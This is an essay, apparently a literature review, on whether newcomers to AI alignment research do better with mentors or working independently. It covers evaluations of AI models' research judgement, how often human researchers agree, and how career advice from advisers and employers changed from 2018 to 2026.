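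Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* comes closer to this kind of choice. It tested whether models could tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred, using the 92 pairs with an estimated 77% agreement between humans. Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and most of the others scored near chance. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty at roughly 10 percentage points for each model because there were so few pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so being good at other work doesn't seem to guarantee this skill.

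Fable 5's mistakes show a risk of using a model as a mentor. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, even though they were instructed not to. When the models couldn't see the question, their accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A beginner who asks which of two plans best answers a question may therefore get the one that follows the question more closely, even if the question is a bad one. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 points, so it is worth asking again with the order reversed.

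Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of human research communities in both the papers they cited and the ideas they proposed. But this comparison measures how well a model predicts what a field will do next, so someone with a neglected agenda like Wentworth's would also score badly, even if the agenda was good.

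### How often experienced researchers agree

The 77% figure overstates how reliable human judges usually are. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of two others who were not part of that researcher's discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
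| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. It helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons. In 19 of those 65, the researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart, the other main condition for inclusion in the final set. High agreement was therefore limited to about 5% of comparisons between proposals for the same question.

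The researchers' agreement also doesn't guarantee that they're right. If two people make independent mistakes and agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. By the earlier calculation of the value of feedback, a learner would get as much information from 100 such verdicts as from 54 finished projects, compared with about six at the usual agreement rate of 53%. But the researchers could also agree often because they share a mistaken assumption, and all ten came from MATS or Constellation, a research centre in the same community.

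The discussions show why they disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A beginner can prevent some of these disagreements by writing clearly and searching the literature, perhaps with an AI model's help. But a better proposal can't remove the disagreements that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23%), or from different views of how much importance, novelty and tractability should count (21%).

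These researchers may also have done worse than a real mentor would. They had at most four years of experience in AI safety and sometimes judged work outside their specialty. One commenter calculated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A supervisor who has followed a project for months knows far more about it. Nobody has measured how much better such a supervisor's judgement is, so a sensible beginner would ask mentors how confident they are and give little weight to a casual opinion.

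The comparison with AI is also uneven, because the researchers clearly beat chance only after talking with a partner, and the models had no partner. When a reader pointed this out, one author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. A beginner may find little difference between an AI model's opinion and one busy researcher's first impression.

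### What this changes for beginners

None of these experiments compared human careers, and nobody has tested whether beginners do better research with AI agents or with a mentor. The results support two opposite guesses about who benefits.

AI agents that run experiments might help people who work alone more than teams, since a team already had people to run its experiments. If agents cut the time needed to test an idea from six months to one, a lone researcher gets 24 results in two years instead of four. By the earlier calculation, those 24 results are about as informative as 100 verdicts from a mentor who is right 75% of the time. A forum commenter on *Research is exploration* argues that taste comes from experience with experiments and loses value as a field moves on. If so, running more experiments should help beginners develop judgement sooner, and a senior researcher's old intuitions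 may be little advantage.

But teams can use the same agents, often with more computing power. Anyone else can also give an agent the tasks that are easiest to delegate, so a beginner who only picks a well-known benchmark and starts a run adds very little. The gain is probably largest for someone who has a neglected question and a good way to score the answers.

The other guess is that judgement becomes the scarce part of research, which makes mentors more valuable. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Owen and Bye caught the inflated results because they checked every claim and already had a good human result for comparison. A beginner working alone on a new question has no such result and may publish noise. An experienced researcher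 could prevent that in a few minutes by asking how many times the agent had repeated the run.

Wen and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. A beginner could use AI agents to pursue a direction that an established team has published but has no time for. That person would have no employer but would be working on someone else's agenda. They would avoid the hardest judgement, which is choosing what to work on, but would give up the originality that Wentworth wants from independent researchers.

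For most beginners, the argument for mentors seems stronger at the moment. AI is weakest at choosing questions and noticing when a result means nothing, and beginners are weak at both too. Someone who can already tell a real improvement from noise has more to gain from working alone with agents. But even a beginner may not need a job on a team if an experienced person will spend an hour reviewing the plan before the agents start and another reviewing the results before anyone publishes them.

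This could change quickly. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation group METR also reports fast progress and warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. For someone starting a five-year PhD, the practical side of research will probably be very different by the end.

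Beginners can also use agents to practise judgement by writing down, before each run, the score they expect and the result that would make them stop. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often did both, and it used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, though that difference could be chance. A person could check dozens of these predictions within a few months and see whether their accuracy was improving. Predictions about which questions will matter take much longer to check, and for those a beginner still has to rely on other people's opinions.

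## What employers and career advisers recommend, and how it has changed

Nobody has compared similar beginners with and without a mentor, so people who give career advice in alignment rely mostly on their own experience. Their guides are good evidence of what experienced people recommended in a given year, but not of whether readers who followed the advice did well. Since 2018, most advisers have preferred some kind of supervision, but the kind they recommend has changed. Beginners' chances of being paid to work without supervision have also changed.

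### Graduate school first

In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), Andrew Critch advised beginners to get into a good graduate school for AI and study whatever helps them understand safety. Once they know enough to contribute, he wrote, they should turn to work that other people might find useful. Until then, he thought they should mainly absorb knowledge and needn't worry if their results had no value for anyone else.

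This amounts to several years of upskilling, though the student would spend much of that time doing research. Critch also wanted students to decide for themselves what to learn, because the gaps in one person's understanding may differ from the gaps in the field. His plan keeps some of the freedom that Wentworth values, but a university provides the income.

Critch mainly worried that people would fool themselves. People were often advised at the time to go into ordinary AI research and be around to help make it safe. He feared that those who did this would feel pressure to pretend their work was relevant, and that companies would fill up with concerned staff who did very little safety research. He had seen something similar in scientists who study the roots of an arbitrary tree species and call it work on climate change. He recommended that beginners instead admit they were still learning.

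### When grants were easier to get

By 2021, a beginner with a plausible plan had a reasonable chance of getting paid to work on alignment without a university or an employer. Wentworth's advice from that year assumed this. Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, wrote, "People don't apply for funding enough." He said that applying to the LTFF took an hour or two and that a rejection probably wouldn't hurt the applicant later. A grant could pay for self-study or independent research, and he thought people could also ask for funding for a therapist, a productivity coach, a laptop or time off from teaching.

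But Rogers-Smith didn't think independent research was the best way to start. In conceptual alignment research, where working alone on a grant was fairly common, he guessed that working closely with a strong researcher was probably better than a PhD, unless the PhD adviser was unusually good. He guessed that a good PhD, in turn, was probably better than independent work. He also told students looking for research experience to choose a topic that interested their supervisor, because he thought pursuing their own ideas at that stage was risky and usually meant getting little mentoring.

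Even when funding was plentiful, a guide that encouraged people to apply for it ranked independent work third. Grants let more people work alone, including those who couldn't find a mentor. Rogers-Smith said mentors were particularly hard to find in conceptual research.

He did see some value in independent thinking. He thought that anyone who directs their own work needs their own view of alignment, and that a lot of the best recent work had come from people, some of them junior, who thought about the whole problem. In a passage adapted from Rohin Shah, he mentioned ten people without PhDs who were doing a research lead's job in April 2022 and clearly deserved funding, but warned that several of them might do much better work in five years if they got a PhD first.

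Rogers-Smith said he knew little about theoretical research, but he suggested a test that takes about 100 hours. Readers would spend 50 hours reading about one topic in alignment and 50 trying to say something new and interesting about it. He told them not to worry much if they had little to say at the end, because the purpose was to find out whether they enjoyed the work and whether it felt productive. People can try independent research this way in the evenings, without a grant.

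He shared Critch's worry about self-deception. He warned that someone can join a safety team and still get stuck on research that sounds helpful but has no path to making AI safer. To avoid this, he advised continuing to develop one's own views and discussing career decisions with people who know more.

### Mentors and small projects

In 2023 and 2024, advisers wrote more about mentors. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo said finding a mentor should be the main priority for inexperienced people, and Gleave recommended a PhD for future research leads. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that learning independently could be a great idea for some people but was "fairly tough for many", because it came with less structure and mentoring.

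gw (2024), in *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, put more weight on finishing a project. gw had a PhD in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, and had worked at start-ups for a couple of years before a fellowship and a job at the research group Timaeus. He thought people generally overestimate how much they need to study, and that spending three to six months just upskilling usually isn't efficient. Two years earlier, Rogers-Smith had encouraged people to seek grants for exactly that.

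gw's plan goes up in small steps. A beginner learns to code, follows a guide to implementing a machine learning paper, then implements another with less help. Next, they look for an open problem that seems doable in a weekend and expect it to take longer. They publish the code and results, and use them to apply for fellowships, grants and jobs while continuing to work. Each project should help them get something slightly bigger.

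The beginner works alone at first, mainly as a way to start working with others. gw suggests choosing a problem that matches the interests of a particular researcher or organisation, then emailing them the results and asking for feedback. A beginner who gets no reply still has a finished project to show someone else. Bloom did something similar when he helped with Nanda's software, though Bloom also had a grant.

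gw expected less from a mentor than Gleave did. He mentioned mentors as people who can reassure a new researcher that their progress is fine, and who can help them see that a failed experiment taught them something. He added that leading AI models were surprisingly good at this for people without a human mentor. Gleave mainly wants a mentor to judge ideas, which even the 2026 models do badly when the question has no score. A beginner who feels well supported by a chatbot may therefore still lack the help that Gleave thinks is essential.

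gw's advice also covers less ground. He wrote it for people who want jobs in experimental research, such as interpretability or testing models, and his experience was with small organisations. He had once felt more strongly that a PhD was generally a bad idea for people who want to have an impact, but by 2024 he thought it depended on the person.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

The 80,000 Hours review of technical safety research is useful because the organisation has updated it over several years. The table compares the 2023 version with the current one.

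| Subject | 2023 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | Great for some, "fairly tough for many" | Same |
| PhD | Practically the default for future leads | Same |
| Effect of AI timelines on the PhD decision | Small | Same |
| When AI could transform society | Plausibly by the end of the 2030s | Same |
| Programmes for newcomers to theory | Suggests MATS | Suggests no programme |
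| Offices for independent researchers | No mention | LISA in London and FAR Labs in Berkeley |
| Internships specifically in AI safety | May be harder to publish and offer less mentoring | Same drawbacks, but only "sometimes" |

The 80,000 Hours page now uses the current names of METR and Coefficient Giving, so it has been edited since 2023, but nearly all the advice is unchanged. The advisers may still agree with it, or someone may have updated the names without reconsidering the rest.

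Some of the advice looks out of date. According to the current page, Google DeepMind would still probably want to interview an aspiring engineer who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, the same test Rogers-Smith quoted in 2022. AI agents can now do much of that coding, so it is worth checking a current job advertisement before planning months of practice.

The new mention of offices is a small change, but it matters for people who work alone, because in a shared office they can meet peers, and perhaps someone who could give them a reference, without joining a programme. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how hard it is to get a desk.

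### What employers wanted in 2025 and 2026

Rogers-Smith reported in 2022 that Google DeepMind required a PhD for its research scientists but not for its research engineers. Either could lead a project if they convinced their manager and collaborators, but only scientists were required to lead one. By July 2026, the company's AGI safety team thought of everyone it was hiring as a "member of technical staff", a title that OpenAI already used in 2022. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that they were not looking for one type of person, and that some recruits would be more like engineers and others more like scientists.

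This may make it easier for someone without a PhD to start by working on other people's ideas and later choose their own, though a shared title doesn't show how often that happens.

Most of the technical teams that MATS interviewed in late 2025 preferred candidates who leaned towards engineering, because they wanted people who could quickly run experiments for research agendas the teams already had.

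Yong (2026), in *Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search*, describes applying for jobs in AI safety and multilingual AI in autumn 2025, when he was a fifth-year doctoral student at Brown University. Most of the opportunities he got were in multilingual work and post-training (the later stages of training a language model), because he had done less research on core safety topics. He turned down his offers, postponed his graduation to 2027 and joined the Astra Fellowship, a mentored programme run by Constellation. He restarted his search in mid-May 2026 and had offers he was excited about before mid-June.

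Yong's first surprise was that only one or two of his papers mattered much during the search. This is encouraging for a beginner with time for only one good project, whether they do it alone or with a mentor. But Yong had spent years writing papers, and his other papers may have helped him get interviews or a place at Astra. A paper's subject also seems to matter, since Yong's strong record in another area had mostly brought him offers in that area.

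A PhD doesn't make the search easy for everyone. Another doctoral student, due to graduate in May 2026, wrote in an online *job diary* (2026) that finding a job in alignment was "super challenging". The student had learned from fine-tuning language models how much engineering matters in safety research, because faster experiments allow more attempts and someone has to work out why a run crashed.

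In a discussion about giving people credits to spend on research, Yong said that he had gained most at Astra from the weekly meetings with his mentors. With credits alone, he thought he would most likely have published work that didn't matter, and he wasn't sure that good feedback at the end would have made up for the lost time. Critch had earlier raised a similar worry. Yong had gone to graduate school first, as Critch recommended, but years of research practice hadn't made him confident that he could choose safety questions alone. A complete beginner probably has more reason to want help.

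In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) collects advice mainly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford in September. She sums up how to get into research with a suggestion from someone she met: "Do things. Ideally with other people." She also reports advice that newcomers need to change their views quickly as they learn, which requires having some views to begin with. She treats the advice as possibilities to test rather than facts.

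Her version is less demanding than Gleave's because the other people don't have to be senior. Two beginners who meet every week can find flaws in each other's plans, even if neither knows which question matters most. They can arrange this more easily than they can find a mentor, and they don't have to be selected for it.

Some of the newest advice is about AI agents. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk*, recommends keeping a list of tasks for agents and always using up one's paid allowance, even on ideas that look unpromising. His agents have sometimes found interesting things that ended up in published papers. A beginner who follows this advice would still have to work out which results to believe. Yong similarly feared that credits might lead to a lot of poor work that somebody would have to review.

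### Considering work other than research

In 2022, advisers were already telling people to consider jobs other than technical research. Rogers-Smith thought it was probably better to do great work in governance, security or grantmaking than mediocre technical research, because a few people have most of the impact in any field. Competition is now another reason to consider other jobs, since even temporary fellowships such as MATS turn away most applicants.

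80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, updated in September 2026, lists careers in policy, security, hardware and fieldbuilding (recruiting and supporting people who work on AI safety) alongside technical research. Hernandez (2026), in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, argues that more people than ever want to do safety research, and that the limits on progress are now political will and market incentives. Her five-day course brought together 19 senior lawyers and specialists in governance and risk from 12 jurisdictions. She wanted people like them to understand the technology well enough to question AI companies' promises, for instance when their employers buy AI systems.

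Even some people who care most about the hardest research problems don't urge others to join them. tsvibt wrote that stopping research on AGI capabilities is more important than working on aligning AGI, and that alignment is so hard that increasing human intelligence is a better investment.

It is less clear which of these alternatives are open to a beginner. In a short forum post, Sudhanshu Kasewa lists the people he thinks are in short supply, including founders, grantmakers, technical research leads and people who can develop and carry out policy. Most of these jobs need experience and judgement that beginners lack. He also lists supporting roles, such as operations, communications and running programmes, some of which are more realistic first jobs.

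Kasewa's list includes leads but not research contributors. If he is right, a crowded field can be short of researchers and still reject most applicants, because it needs leads and most applicants aren't ready to lead. The shortage of managers that 80,000 Hours describes would have the same effect. An applicant who hears only that alignment needs more researchers may misjudge their chances.

Kasewa also says that people who get things done are in more demand than people in "learning mode". This fits gw's advice to start a project early and is almost the opposite of what Critch told beginners in 2018.

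### Why the advice changed

Grant money per applicant has fallen. The LTFF received far more applications, raised its standards after FTX collapsed and is now closing. Rogers-Smith told readers to apply to the LTFF by default, and the FTX Future Fund was another of the seven funding sources he listed. But Ngo and Gleave recommended mentors for their feedback, not because grants were scarce, and Rogers-Smith already preferred mentors when grants were easy to get. Scarcer money therefore does more to explain why fewer people can follow Wentworth's advice than why advisers prefer mentors.

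The growth of mentored programmes is also well documented. In mid-2022, Rogers-Smith described MATS as one way to absorb an experienced researcher's view of the field, but its applications were closed at the time. By November 2026, Larkin listed many programmes that take outsiders and pay them or cover their costs, including several designed for people changing careers. Most say applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Pivotal fellows meet their mentors every week, twice as often as Gleave's minimum, and also get weekly support from a research manager.

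With so many programmes, an adviser can recommend mentoring without recommending a five-year PhD. This seems to best explain the move from graduate school towards short fellowships, but it doesn't show why the programmes grew. Funders may have paid for them because they already thought beginners needed mentors.

The growth doesn't help all beginners equally. Two of Larkin's most recent additions are the Anthropic Residency, for established technical leaders, and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Application windows are also short, and many of the winter programmes had already closed by October. Larkin recommends filling in expression-of-interest forms when nothing is open. Someone who misses a deadline may have to wait several months, and could sensibly spend them on a small project of the kind gw suggests.

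There is decent evidence of a move towards experimental work. In 2022, Rogers-Smith gave theoretical research its own section and named Wentworth as someone doing it on grants. gw's 2024 guide covered only experimental jobs. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested MATS to people interested in theory. Its current review mentions MATS under experimental research and says the program's mentors focus mainly on that. A comment on *we do not live by course alone* calls theoretical alignment "virtually dead", which is an exaggeration, since Wentworth and tsvibt still work on it. But there are clearly more jobs for people who run experiments.

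This change has mixed effects on the case for working alone. Experimental jobs are mostly on teams, but Gleave thinks fast experiments are the kind of work people can learn with the least mentoring. If nothing else had changed, advisers might have become more relaxed about beginners working alone, at least on small models.

There is little evidence that shorter expected timelines explain the change in advice. Rogers-Smith wrote in 2022 that a PhD looks bad if AGI is five years away and is less of a problem if it is fifteen, so timelines could explain a preference for shorter training. Kendiukhov mentions that a recent post about preparing for AGI within a year prompted a lot of discussion. But 80,000 Hours still says that timelines barely affect the PhD decision, in the same words it used in 2023. Yong cited the approach of AGI as a reason to move into safety at once, but then spent several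 months on a fellowship and delayed his graduation. A short timeline is a reason to avoid long training, but it doesn't help a beginner decide whether to spend the next three months alone or with a mentor.

The remaining explanation is that advisers changed their minds after seeing how independent grantees did. Hobbhahn's account of a typical grant and the LTFF manager's view that people are generally more productive at organisations both suggest that this happened to some extent. Shimi ended Refine partly because of how it had gone. These impressions are based on small or unknown numbers of people, and none of the guides cites outcome data on independent researchers. Experience may well have changed the advice, but readers can't check whether the cases the advisers remembered were representative.

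### How far to trust the advisers

The advisers may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them helped write each other's guides. Rogers-Smith copied material from Gleave, Shah and others, with their help, and got comments from Ngo. 80,000 Hours based much of its review on his guide, and Gleave and Shah checked the review. Gleave later wrote the most detailed case for a PhD, and Shah now leads the DeepMind team that was hiring in July.

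Many advisers also stand to gain from the advice they give. Employers benefit from a large pool of trained applicants and lose little if an applicant spends two years preparing for a job that goes to someone else. Programme staff need good applicants, and Hernandez was writing about a course she had helped to lead. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving, also funds people moving into the field. People who work alone aren't neutral either, since they would like to think they chose well.

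The commenter who called theoretical alignment dead makes a harsher version of this complaint. They think a few organisations control the funding, decide what counts as an opportunity, and favour work that fits their own beliefs. Carey's complaint about large funders gives this some support. But a funder with narrow interests could still be right that beginners learn faster with a mentor, so the complaint is a better reason to distrust advice about which subject to choose than advice about how to learn.

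Advisers also don't meet a representative group of beginners. gw recalls being rejected for career coaching, then feeling stressed, confused and lonely for months. He found his job at Timaeus through an online forum, and only afterwards started going to the conferences where junior people asked him for advice. Programme staff and managers mostly get to know the people they accept, so they may advise those people well but know much less about what works for everyone else.
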